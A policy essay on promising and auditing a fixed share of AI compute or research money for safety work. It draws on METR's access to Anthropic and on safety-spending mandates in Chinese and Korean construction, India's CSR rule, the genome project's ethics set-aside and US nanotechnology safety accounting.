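A company that slows down while its rivals don't has strong reasons to cheat. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure isn't robust enough for this. They think additional auditing measures could keep the error around 6 percent even under significant pressure. That estimate assumes the additional measures are in place, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about a company that has only built the log.

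A 6 percent error would matter a lot if it were 6 percent of the company's total compute, but hardly at all if it were 6 percent of the reported share. It is safer to plan for the first case, since a company could mislabel or hide work on any of its chips. The table shows how each error would affect a reported share of all compute.

| Reported safety share | True share if the error is 6% of the reported figure | True share if the error is 6% of all compute |
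|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.6% to 6.4% | 0% to 12% |
| 25% | 23.5% to 26.5% | 19% to 31% |

With the larger error, a company that reports 6 percent might be doing no safety research at all, and one that reports 25 percent is doing at least 19. To prove that it had reached 25 percent, a company would have to report 31. An auditor therefore couldn't verify the AI Futures Project's starting minimum of about 5 percent. However, the group chose that figure to be harmless even if companies misused all of it. The error would matter much less for the 70 percent customer minimum, because a company reporting 70 percent would be giving customers at least 64.

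The same error matters more for promises about research compute, because the total is smaller. In the example lab, a possible error of 6 of the 100 units of compute would be 10.9 percent of the 55 research units. A claim like Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute would amount to 3.3 units there, little more than half the possible error.

The same error can weaken a limit on capability research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. A company that reported 15 percent but hid another 6 percent would be using 21 percent of its compute for capability research, two fifths more than the cap allows.

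Misclassified work and compute held elsewhere are among the weak points that worry Dean and Larsen most. Compute held with a partner or supplier is hard for an auditor to find because it may not appear in the company's log. They want each report to state explicitly that the company isn't misclassifying work or holding compute elsewhere. A company determined to cheat could still do so, but it would have to lie outright, which is easier to punish than a debatable classification.

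### Publishing the research instead of judging it

The hardest part of the audit is deciding which projects count as safety work, and the AI Futures Project proposes a plan that avoids most of this. A company must publish all the code and outputs that its safety compute produces, with limited exceptions. Auditors check that the company used enough compute and published the results. The company will probably keep most capability research out of its safety share, because publishing that research could help competitors.

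Publication replaces only the classification step, because auditors would still need the log to know how much compute was used. It also lets people who know more about a subject than the auditor does examine the evidence. An outside researcher could read the published code and notice that a supposed honesty project was mostly about improving coding performance.

Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, favours going much further, so that everybody can see roughly anything an AI company's researchers can see. Cotra works at METR, the outside group that assessed Anthropic, and so has some experience relying on private evidence. In a later essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly prove false. A compute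 share could be such a claim if the company settles its definitions first, though it is much harder to audit whether the research made anyone safer.

Publication may force a company to give away methods that improve its products, which would discourage safety research with commercial value. It could also speed up everyone else's AI. The AI Futures Project sees one advantage of slowing down American companies as leaving Chinese companies with worse algorithms to steal, but publishing research with a large spillover would give them some algorithms.

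Some safety research is also dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model will help with biological weapons might include the information the model should withhold, and a detailed account of how a company monitors its agents could help someone evade it. Companies need exceptions for such work, but somebody then has to judge which projects qualify, which brings back part of the problem publication was meant to remove. If a company could withhold half of its safety projects, the rule would do little to stop it from hiding capability research among them.

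Publication also doesn't guarantee quality. A company could meet a 25 percent minimum by running pointless experiments and publishing all the output. It might avoid this out of embarrassment, since outsiders would see the waste, but an auditor who checked only for publication would have to accept it. Publication still seems a good default for alignment research, but a poor one for monitoring and security, where there are often legitimate reasons for secrecy.

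### Who can punish a false figure

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures where they would be punished for misreporting. Companies would first include the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish, then report them in financial disclosures or under a regulation with real penalties.

SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making materially false statements about whether it complies with its own framework. If a company put its safety share in the framework, a false report that it had met the share would break the law. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for these companies. One percent of Anthropic's compute spending, at the 2026 rate Gan cites, is about $220 million a year. The law also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake in classifying work probably wouldn't be a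 violation.

Securities law is more threatening. Investors can sue a listed company, and regulators can fine it, over a false statement that is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Executives also have to certify the company's financial reports personally. Gan has already used Anthropic's stock-market filing to estimate how much of its compute goes to customers. But a false safety share might not be material, since some investors might be pleased that a company had spent less on safety than it claimed. A company could be in more trouble if it had told investors that its safety work protected it from lawsuits or regulation.

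Consumer-protection law covers more kinds of statement, including blog posts and advertisements. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks the order. A false claim that "25 percent of our compute went to safety last quarter" would be easier to challenge than OpenAI's vaguer 2023 pledge.

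Dean and Larsen expect liability to help even if nobody sues, because a chief executive and board who could be punished for a false report would want their own staff to check it. They concede that executives could still lie, and that employees could deceive the executives, so an outside auditor with good access is still necessary.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best evidence of what such access yields in practice. METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it didn't check the company's 6 percent safety figure, but it used much of the information an auditor of a safety share would want. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews,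 and reviewed data on training compute, headcount, test results and the use of AI.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence. That review could identify gaps in Anthropic's argument, but access to internal data in the autumn let METR make its own estimate. It estimated a twofold speedup, although it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

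METR could also compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. In its public August risk report, the company described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording may have been accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. A company could similarly report a safety share of "more than 5 percent" when its internal estimates ranged from 3 to 8 percent.

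METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. So METR was free to publish an unwelcome conclusion, and an auditor of a safety promise would need the same freedom.

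METR had much less freedom to publish its reasons. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than a silent redaction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, and thinks Congress should subpoena the company.

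On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a British parliamentary committee's request for the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A safety share should be easier to disclose, because a single percentage reveals little about how a company trains its models. The descriptions of 30 random projects would be more sensitive, and a company with the same right to redact could leave readers with little more than the percentage.

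Regular audits would also take more work than a single visit. METR's assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks. If each of 26 reports a year took that long, a single company would need about 14 auditors working full time. Automated checks and experience would presumably reduce this number, but somebody has to pay for the AI used in the checking. METR took no money from Anthropic but did accept free use of its models. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI likewise paid for the AI credits in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, which cost $400,000. A company that supplies an auditor's credits could cut the work short when it becomes awkward for the company.

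Anthropic also let METR in voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators and has committed to giving them access like an employee's. He proposes that legislation require both audits and embedded evaluators. Without such a law, a company that fell short of its promised share could stop inviting the auditor.

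## Fixing the ratio in law

A law could set the share that companies spend on safety, as well as guarantee an auditor access. South Korea has set one for construction since 1988, and China sets one for mining, building and other dangerous industries. India requires large companies to spend 2 percent of their profits on social causes. Economists have studied the Indian rule closely, and although it doesn't concern safety or engineering, it offers the best evidence on how companies react to a compulsory minimum.

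### China's safety charge

In November 2022, China's Ministry of Finance and Ministry of Emergency Management (2022) replaced a 2012 rule on what companies must spend on work safety. The new rule, *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法* (roughly, "measures for setting aside and using work-safety expenses"), covers twelve groups of industries. Each company sets money aside at a fixed rate and may spend it only on safety, but keeps the money itself rather than paying it as a tax.

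The denominator depends on the industry. These are some of the rates:

| Industry | What the charge is based on | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | Tonnes mined | 5 to 50 yuan per tonne |
| Housing, railways and metros | Construction cost | 3% |
| Roads and ports | Construction cost | 1.5% |
| Passenger transport | Last year's revenue | 1.5% |
| Making or storing hazardous goods | Last year's revenue | 4.5% of the first 10 million yuan, falling in steps to 0.2% above 1 billion |
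| Machinery, including computers | Last year's revenue | 2.35% of the first 10 million yuan, falling in steps to 0.05% above 5 billion |

Because the rates fall as revenue rises, a chemical maker with revenue of 10 million yuan sets aside 450,000 yuan, or 4.5 percent, while one with revenue of 2 billion yuan sets aside about 9.4 million, or less than 0.5 percent. This makes sense if much of the cost of safety is fixed, since even a small plant needs alarms and an emergency plan.

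For AI, a rate that falls with company size would probably be a mistake, because the biggest companies tend to train the most capable models. The coal rates are a better precedent. An open-pit mine sets aside 5 yuan per tonne, and an underground mine prone to sudden bursts of gas or rock sets aside 50. An AI law could likewise raise the required share as a company's models become more dangerous, whatever the company's size.

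### The charge on one building project

If a developer wants apartment blocks that will cost 200 million yuan to build, a 3 percent safety charge comes to 6 million yuan. Every builder that bids has to list the 6 million separately and can't reduce it to offer a lower price, so at least on paper, a builder can't win the contract by budgeting less for safety.

The developer has to pay the builder at least 3 million yuan, half of the charge, within a month of the start of work. The builder then books the charge each month in proportion to the work done, so it books 600,000 yuan in a month when it completes a tenth of the project. It returns any money left after the final accounts to the developer. The builder therefore can't legally profit from skimping on safety, but it also has little reason to look for cheaper ways to be safe.

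The builder can spend the money on things like guardrails, fire protection, gas monitoring, rescue equipment, protective clothing, training, inspections and liability insurance. The list ends with other spending "directly related" to safety, which is open to interpretation. The builder can't use the money for its employees' pay or benefits, though it can pay rewards to workers who report hazards. It also can't count the safety equipment that the law already requires it to design and install as part of a new project.

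That last exclusion should make the charge pay for extra safety, but another article requires companies to give priority to spending that brings them up to legal safety standards or fixes problems that officials have told them to fix. Some of the 6 million yuan may therefore pay for work the builder had to do anyway.

Outside construction, companies carry unspent money into the next year. If a company's unspent balance reaches three times the previous year's charge, it stops setting money aside until the balance falls. If it spends less than 60 percent of a year's charge, it has to send the local safety regulator a written explanation, which its board or shareholders must review first. If it overspends, it adds the difference to the balance at the end of the year.

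All companies must account for the money separately and keep invoices or other proof of each payment. The rule sets no fines of its own, but officials can order a company to correct a breach by a deadline and then punish it under China's work-safety and accounting laws.

A 2023 inspection form for building companies records how much a company should have set aside for safety, how much it did set aside, how much it spent properly and how much it misused. An AI regulator could collect the same four figures in chip-hours, rather than a single percentage that would hide most of them. But the form doesn't record accidents, so even perfect returns couldn't show whether the money made anyone safer.

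Some of the paperwork is also easy to produce. A sample annual safety-spending plan on a government website in the city of Linyi already contains the 3 percent rate and the permitted uses. A builder replaces the red text with its own details and adds its stamp. Such a plan provides almost no evidence of actual spending unless somebody compares it with the invoices.

### South Korea's construction charge

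South Korean builders must also budget a percentage for preventing accidents and illness at work. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2010), in *The current status and problem analysis of the occupational safety and health expenses in construction*, describe a table with five types of construction and three sizes of project. For ordinary building work, the rates before a revision in 2024–25 were as follows:

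| Cost of materials and direct labour | Safety charge |
|---|---|
| Below 500 million won | 2.93% |
| 500 million to 5 billion won | 1.86% plus 5.349 million won |
| 5 billion won or more | 1.97% |

In the middle band, the charge is a fixed sum plus a share of the cost of materials and labour. If these cost 1 billion won, the fixed sum is 5.349 million won and the share is 18.6 million, which together come to about 2.4 percent. A promise with a similar structure suits an AI lab with fixed safety costs.

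Lee and colleagues complained that the government hadn't moved the boundaries between the bands since 1988, despite decades of rising prices. A project that cost just under 500 million won in 1988 would have cost over 500 million won later, so the required safety percentage would have been lower for the same work. Fixed boundaries would go out of date much faster in AI, where a company's compute can triple in a year.

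Korea's list of permitted purchases caused more trouble than its rates. Builders could originally spend the charge only on listed items. Lee and colleagues found that builders kept asking officials about sensible purchases that weren't listed, because they feared an inspector would call them misuse. In 2012 the government switched to a list of prohibited purchases and allowed anything else that fits the charge's purpose, according to the trade magazine 설비건설 (2012).

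That change was reasonable for building sites, where an inspector can look at a safety net and see what it's for, but it would be riskier for AI. If a law allowed every use of compute except those on a list, companies could relabel capability research as something not on the list. But a fixed list of permitted uses would soon miss new kinds of safety research. The best option is probably a list of permitted purposes, with an official who can approve additions within days.

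Korea has also restricted the spending of safety money away from the building site. Before a revision in July 2002, only builders with a separate safety department of at least three people could use the money at head office, according to the Ministry of Labour's text of the revision (2002). They could spend at most 500 million won a year there, including anything left from the year before. The limit presumably kept safety money from being spent on general overheads. An AI company could similarly charge part of its shared storage or networking to its safety budget, so a compute law would need a limit too.

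Clients and site supervisors check how builders use the safety money. If a builder leaves some unspent or spends it on something else, the client can cut the contract price or demand the money back. This gives the client a financial reason to check the spending, which an AI company's customers wouldn't have.

A single rate can also be wrong for a particular project. *Occupational Safety and Health Management Expenses for Large-scale Construction Projects in Korea* (Park, Kim and Cheon, 2025) examines the gap between the legal formula and what large projects need. Another study, of 144 public-housing sites, tests whether the recent revision makes up for shortages of safety money in civil engineering work such as roads and landscaping. Both address the risk that a builder can follow the law and still have too little money for safety.

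### Whether the charges prevent accidents

Lee and colleagues write that the Korean charge contributed greatly to reducing accidents in construction. They may be right, but a fall in accidents after 1988 isn't enough to show it, because better machinery, stricter inspections and more experienced workers could have had the same effect.

*The Benefit Cost Analysis of the Accident Prevention Cost in Construction Work* (2005) took a more direct approach, surveying 526 Korean building sites and using regression, a way of fitting a formula to data, to estimate accident frequency and losses from the amount spent on prevention. But builders may spend more on dangerous sites, which could make spending look useless or even harmful when it had prevented many accidents. Careful builders may also both spend more on safety and manage their workers better, which could make spending look more effective than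 it is.

*Analyzing the Detail Item Characteristics of Safety Management Expenses* (Lee and Jeong, 2023) reports that accident and death rates in Korean construction were still five times those of industry as a whole in 2022, 34 years after the charge began. This doesn't show that the charge failed, because building work is dangerous and the rates might have been worse without it.

A convincing study would compare similar projects just above and below a boundary where the required rate changes, or follow similar companies when a government raises the rate for only some of them. The evidence from Korea is much weaker than that, and China's spending returns don't make up for it. A state can probably make companies budget for safety, but it is unclear how many accidents this prevents.

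### India's 2 percent rule

India's rule is easier to study because it applies only to companies above certain sizes. Since the financial year ending in March 2015, it has covered companies with net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time), or with sales or net worth above much higher thresholds. Each company must aim to spend at least 2 percent of its average profit over the previous three years on causes such as education, health or the environment. Its board needs a committee to plan the spending, and a company that spends less has to explain why.

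Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, used data on nearly 4,000 companies to compare those the rule covered with those it didn't, before and after the rule took effect. They found that it raised the chance that a company spent anything on these causes by about 33 percentage points. Many companies hadn't reported this spending before 2015, and Dharmapala and Khanna counted missing figures as zero, so part of the increase may be better reporting.

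When news broke in August 2010 that the 2 percent would be compulsory, companies just above the profit threshold lost about 3 percent of their stock-market value relative to those just below it. Dharmapala and Khanna roughly estimate that a third of this loss reflected the cost of compliance and disclosure.

The most worrying result concerns companies that were already generous. India's 100 largest listed companies had to disclose their spending a year early, and Dharmapala and Khanna found usable figures for 55 of them:

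| | Companies | Share of profit before | Share of profit after | Total before (billion rupees) | Total after (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% before the rule | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| At or above 2% before the rule | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |

Total spending rose by about a sixth. But the ten generous companies had provided more than half of the original total, and their cuts offset 40 percent of the increase from the other 45.

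Companies that spend an unusually large amount in one year often spend less the next, just by chance. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this using companies that began between 1 and 2 percent, above the typical level of about 1 percent. Chance alone should have lowered their spending, but it rose by about 0.4 percentage points. Companies also bunched at 2 percent after the rule began, which chance wouldn't explain. Still, the result comes from ten companies over two years, with no large companies outside the rule for comparison.

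*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023), a later study with more data and a comparison group, also found that companies that had given voluntarily cut back once the rule covered them. According to a summary of the study, *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (Tantri, 2023), spending fell from 10.8 to 3.6 percent of profit at companies that started above 2 percent, and rose from 0.7 to 2.2 percent at those that started below it.

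The fall from 10.8 to 3.6 percent overstates the effect of the law, because generous companies outside the rule also cut their spending. Companies under the rule cut theirs by about 30 percent of the earlier average more than those companies did. That difference is the better estimate of the law's effect, and it is still large.

Accounts of this study disagree about whether total spending rose or fell. Tantri reports a rise of 82 percent, but Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) reports a fall of 33 percent. That fall matches Tantri's estimate for the generous companies alone, so the school probably applied the estimate to all companies. Dharmapala and Khanna's totals also point to a rise.

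### Why generous companies cut back

Generous companies may have been spending to stand out. Dharmapala and Khanna give an example in which good companies spend 4 percent and bad ones nothing. Once the law makes the bad ones spend 2 percent, the good ones might need to spend 8 percent to look as different as before, and may decide it isn't worth it. This would fit Rajgopal and Tantri's finding that the generous companies raised their advertising by about 25 percent as they cut their social spending.

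Managers may also have come to see two percent as the normal amount, or the law may have made giving feel like a chore. One executive told the Columbia researchers that boards now ask "does it count as CSR" (corporate social responsibility) instead of what the company should do.

AI companies might react the same way. Leike called OpenAI's Superalignment team a good retention tool, so a large safety effort can help a company keep staff who care about safety. If the law required every lab to promise the same share, the promise would no longer make a lab stand out.

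The risk that labs above the minimum will cut back to it matters most when the minimum is low. Suppose two labs of equal size give safety 12 percent and 2 percent of their compute. A 5 percent minimum would raise the average from 7 percent to 8.5 percent if the first lab changed nothing, but would lower it to 5 percent if both labs settled at the minimum. A 15 percent minimum would raise the average either way, since both labs are below it. This is an argument against leaving the AI Futures Project's 5 percent starting minimum in place for long, though few labs may be far enough above it to cut much.

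Regulators could also publish each lab's actual share. Having an auditor announce only that a lab passed would better protect the lab's secrets, but the public couldn't tell a lab that spends 12 percent from one that spends 5 percent. Banning labs from lowering their share is a worse idea, because a lab would then hesitate to raise its share even for a year.

### Whether companies spent the money well

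Higher spending seemed to improve companies' behaviour, at least according to outside ratings. *Beyond disclosure*, a study of 238 companies in 32 countries, compared Indian companies with similar ones elsewhere. The Indian companies' environmental and social ratings improved after the rule, for results as well as policies.

Among Indian companies that had spent less than 2 percent, 87 percent spent more after the rule, but only 29 percent reached 2 percent. The ratings rose for companies that increased their spending, but much less if the money went to political causes or opaque family trusts. They rose strongly only for companies whose committees were independent and had relevant expertise. Since companies chose how seriously to take the rule, better-run ones may have improved for other reasons. Still, an AI law that counted the chips used for safety but ignored who chose the projects would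 be risky.

The Indian rule also excludes spending that is part of a company's normal business. This prevents companies from relabeling existing expenses to meet the requirement, but *Focus on Private Sector* (2015) warned that companies might drop useful projects that also benefited them. A strict definition of AI safety research carries the same risk.

### What a compute law could copy

Separate accounts would work well for AI labs too. A lab can label safety jobs in its compute log, just as a Chinese builder keeps safety invoices, and an inspector can compare the hours due with the hours used. The Chinese rule on early payment would also help. If a lab had to give safety researchers half of their compute for each quarter by the middle of the quarter, it couldn't leave all of it until the end.

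China's treatment of unspent money needs more adjustment for compute, because a lab can't save this month's chip-hours for next month. It can only make up a shortfall with later hours, which get easier to supply as the lab grows. Suppose a lab with 100 units of compute must give 20 to safety but gives only 15 for six months. If its capacity then doubles, the missing 5 units are only 2.5 percent of its compute. The law should therefore carry the shortfall forward as 5 percent of compute, or 10 of the 200 units, on top of the normal share.

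Requiring companies to explain a shortfall is worth copying, but it isn't enough, because an AI company could easily write that good safety projects were hard to find. Only about a third of the large Indian companies that Dharmapala and Khanna checked spent the required 2 percent in the first year. Nearly all the others gave an explanation, often a vague one about the rule being new or good causes being hard to find.

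Chinese builders have to return what they don't spend, and a version of this could work for compute. If a lab missed its share for two quarters in a row, it could owe the missing compute to outside safety researchers. The lab would then save no compute by falling short, and the chips would still be used if it really was short of ideas for safety research. The lab would need to give outsiders secure access, and someone independent would have to choose who gets it.

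## Reserving a share of public research money

Governments can also promise a share of their own research money. In the statement published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, scientists asked governments to at least match the proportion they requested from companies. The United States has two precedents, both with much smaller shares. By law, it reserves 5 percent of a genome research budget for ethical and legal questions. It has also counted how much of its nanotechnology research is about safety, without requiring a set amount.

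### The genome project's 5 percent

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Geneticists expected it to produce tests for many inherited diseases well before treatments, and people worried that employers and insurers would use the test results against them.

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, led the Human Genome Project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. At a press conference in October 1988, Watson responded to a reporter's question by setting aside 3 to 5 percent of the project's budget to study its effects on society. Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, writes that Watson made this decision on his own and that it surprised the congressional subcommittee funding the NIH as much as everybody else. Juengst ran the programme, known as ELSI (for "ethical, legal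 and social implications"), until 1994.

The programme started with 3 percent of the NIH genome centre's grant money and reached 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other main US funder, contributed 3 percent of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) lists later programmes abroad with similar shares, including 4 percent of a €189 million Dutch genomics budget and 2 to 5 percent of some Norwegian programmes. The share Watson gave in answer to a reporter had become something of an international norm, although nobody seems to have worked out what the research would cost.

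Congress made the share compulsory in 1993. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the genome institute to make "not less than 5 percent" available for proposals on ethical and legal issues. The minimum does not apply for a year if the director certifies to two congressional committees that too few of the ethics proposals met the NIH's review requirements.

The institute, now called the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), has stayed just above the minimum in recent years, as the figures from Dolan and colleagues show:

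| Year | Outside research budget | Ethics programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $391 million | $21 million | 5.37% |
| 2019 | $405 million | $21 million | 5.19% |
| 2020 | $430 million | $22 million | 5.12% |
| 2021 | $437 million | $23 million | 5.26% |

The denominator here includes only money for outside researchers, not the institute's own laboratories. The law refers more broadly to money for carrying out the institute's purposes. Lawyers would need to judge whether the institute's reading is correct, but adding more than $23 million to the 2021 denominator would put the share below the 5 percent minimum.

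The set-aside money reaches researchers. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) shows that it grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.5 million in 2023. In 2023, about 60 percent went to research that scholars had proposed themselves, 22 percent went to centres and events that the institute had initiated, and most of the rest paid for training. The programme is still running, and NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposes only minor changes to its grants.

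### What the ethics money bought

Researchers in this field have produced thousands of articles and books. NHGRI also credits them with helping to build support for a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and with informing a 2013 Supreme Court ruling that nobody can patent naturally occurring genes. These claims are plausible but hard to test, since other people campaigned for the same changes and NHGRI is assessing its own programme. Dolan and colleagues make similar claims, but Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds. They argue more convincingly that almost no research on the social effects of new technologies existed before the programme, so lawmakers would have had little to draw on without it.

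Critics complained from the start that the programme paid scholars without giving them much influence over policy. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives recommended a separate advisory commission, because the programme's main purpose was to support academic research.

The programme did have a working group that was more directly involved in policy, with task forces on insurance and privacy. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned, accusing the genome centre of interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had to have limits. An outside review then recommended that a new committee under the health secretary handle policy. The remaining members resigned, and the group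 had stopped its advisory work by 1997. The law kept the 5 percent for ethics in place throughout, but it didn't protect the people who wanted to use that money to challenge the project's managers.

Watson may never have wanted a challenge. Andrews reported hearing Watson tell a meeting that the aim was a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying that the programme "kept us from being attacked". The first remark could have been a joke, and Juengst gives a more generous account, in which Watson thought responsible scientists should plan for the effects of their work.

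A research project is badly placed to fund criticism of itself, even when the people running it mean well. Two of the programme's early grantees noticed that a list of research priorities for the project left out perhaps the most important question, whether the project should go ahead at that time. They thought this was unremarkable, since the project couldn't pay for an independent assessment of its own value. If a government put its AI safety money inside a programme for promoting AI, researchers would probably struggle to get grants to study whether AI development should slow down.

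Juengst defends the programme by saying it was meant to build a community of experts whom policymakers could consult, not to serve as a commission. Dolan and colleagues partly agree, and think it would be a mistake to demand that such research show a direct effect on policy. But they want funders to make clear who is responsible for turning findings into policy. This seems right, because a set-aside can't make anyone act on the expertise it creates. Somebody also has to choose the research questions. When asked whether the programme was too broad or too focused, a committee reviewing it for NHGRI answered "Both!", partly because nobody was setting compelling priorities.

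### Counting safety research in nanotechnology

Nanotechnology involves controlling matter at a scale of billionths of a metre, where materials can behave in unfamiliar ways. Some nanoparticles are small enough to enter human cells, which raised the question of whether they were dangerous.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001, coordinates the work of about 25 US agencies. It has no research budget and can't tell agencies what to fund, so it couldn't have enforced a minimum. It only added up what the agencies reported as research on environmental, health and safety risks. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal spending for Congress, gives the totals:

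| Fiscal year | Reported safety research (2010 dollars) | Share of nanotechnology research |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $43.3 million | 3% |
| 2007 | $53.5 million | 3% |
| 2008 | $71.9 million | 4% |
| 2009 | $76.6 million | 4% |
| 2010 | $90.2 million | 5% |

Campaigners wanted about 10 percent, which would have been roughly $190 million in 2010.

Part of the increase came from counting more agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission appear in the totals only from 2009, and they reported $7.8 million in 2010. Without them, the 2010 share would have been about 4.3 percent instead of 4.7. The FDA carried out 15 projects on the health risks of nanomaterials between 2004 and 2007, so it was doing some of this research before the totals included it.

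A bigger problem was that some of the reported projects weren't mainly about safety. For GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), auditors read the abstracts or grant applications of all 119 safety projects that five agencies had reported for 2006, and discussed the doubtful ones with officials. They concluded that 22 projects (18.5 percent) had some other main purpose. These accounted for $6.5 million of the $37 million total (17.6 percent). Removing them lowers safety's share of federal nanotechnology research in 2006 from 2.9 percent to 2.4 percent.

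Most of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to solve other environmental or safety problems. Some were developing better water filters or ways to clean up polluted soil, and one type of project at the workplace-safety institute, NIOSH, aimed to build sensors for toxic gases. These projects are worthwhile, but developing a better water filter doesn't establish whether the particles in it are poisonous.

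The mistake came from a change in the reporting categories. Until 2004, agencies could report such projects under "nanoscale processes for environmental improvement". A new system dropped that category in 2005 while many of the projects were still running, and officials moved them to the safety category because no other category fitted better. Agencies also had no instructions for dividing a project between categories. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds general science, was responsible for 20 of the 22 projects.

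The categories also left out some useful work. The NIH was developing ways to deliver drugs with nanoparticles, which required finding out whether the particles were toxic or built up in the body. None of this counted as safety research because its main purpose was treatment. The audited figure is therefore a better measure of research intended to study risk than of everything people were learning about risk. AI companies face the same difficulty when they classify their own work.

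GAO recommended better guidance for agencies, and the White House science office generally agreed, but no guidance followed. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. When it examined 236 safety projects from 2010, it found that 43, again 18 percent, weren't clearly directed at risk. This finding was slightly weaker than the one in 2008, when GAO judged that 18 percent definitely had another main purpose. The cause was similar, as NSF officials said they had reported any project with some relevance to safety.

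No one established how much safety research the country needed, either. In 2012, GAO recommended that the government set performance targets and estimate the resources required. According to GAO, an official confirmed in June 2016 that there were still no such estimates, and no public targets with deadlines beyond what was in two earlier planning documents. Without them, no one could judge whether 5 or 10 percent was the right share.

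### Working out a public share for AI

Most federal money for nanotechnology safety research in 2006 was spent outside NIOSH, the nearest thing to a dedicated safety institute. NIOSH spent $3.8 million, or 0.3 percent of federal nanotechnology research spending. The NSF reported $21 million, more than half of all the safety money, although safety was a small part of its work. Dividing the budget of a government's AI safety institute by the government's total spending on AI research could therefore understate the share spent on safety.

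A reliable figure for the United States, Britain, the EU or China would likewise have to include safety grants from general research funders, which somebody would have to identify by reading the grants. It would also have to exclude what the safety institutes spend on work other than research, such as advising ministers. For the EU, it would have to cover research funded by national governments as well as by the European Commission. A percentage calculated without these steps could easily be several times too high or too low.

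The think tank IFP wants $84 million a year for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That would be at least a third of the government's spending on AI research only if the total were $252 million or less. The table compares this request with the two precedents, assuming a public AI research budget of $3 billion.

| | Safety or ethics money | Total | Share | Increase needed to reach one third |
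|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome institute, 2021 | $23 million | $437 million | 5.3% | 6 times |
| Nanotechnology, 2010, as reported | $90 million | $1.9 billion | 4.7% | 7 times |
| Nanotechnology, 2006, after the audit | $31 million | $1.3 billion | 2.4% | 14 times |
| IFP's request, with an assumed total | $84 million | $3 billion | 2.8% | 12 times |

If other agencies spent another $100 million on AI safety, the share in the last row would rise to 6.1 percent, still less than a fifth of the share the scientists asked for.

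### Matching the companies or filling the gaps

The main argument for matching is consistency. A government that spends 3 percent of its own AI research money on safety isn't in a strong position to demand that companies spend a third of theirs.

But public AI research is often very different from the leading companies' work. A grant for detecting crop diseases with AI adds little to the danger of losing control of a superhuman system, so there is no obvious reason to match it with half as much safety spending. That danger comes mainly from the companies, whose budgets are far larger. If half of Anthropic's roughly $22 billion in annual compute spending went to research, a third of that research spending would be $3.7 billion, more than the entire $3 billion public budget assumed above.

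A uniform share would also suit some public agencies badly. In 2006 NIOSH reported that all its nanotechnology research was about safety, and the Environmental Protection Agency reported 82 percent. The NSF reported 6 percent and the national standards institute 3 percent. These differences make sense because the agencies have different jobs. If a government sets a share, it should apply that share to the whole research budget and let the agencies that need answers about risk spend most of the reserved money.

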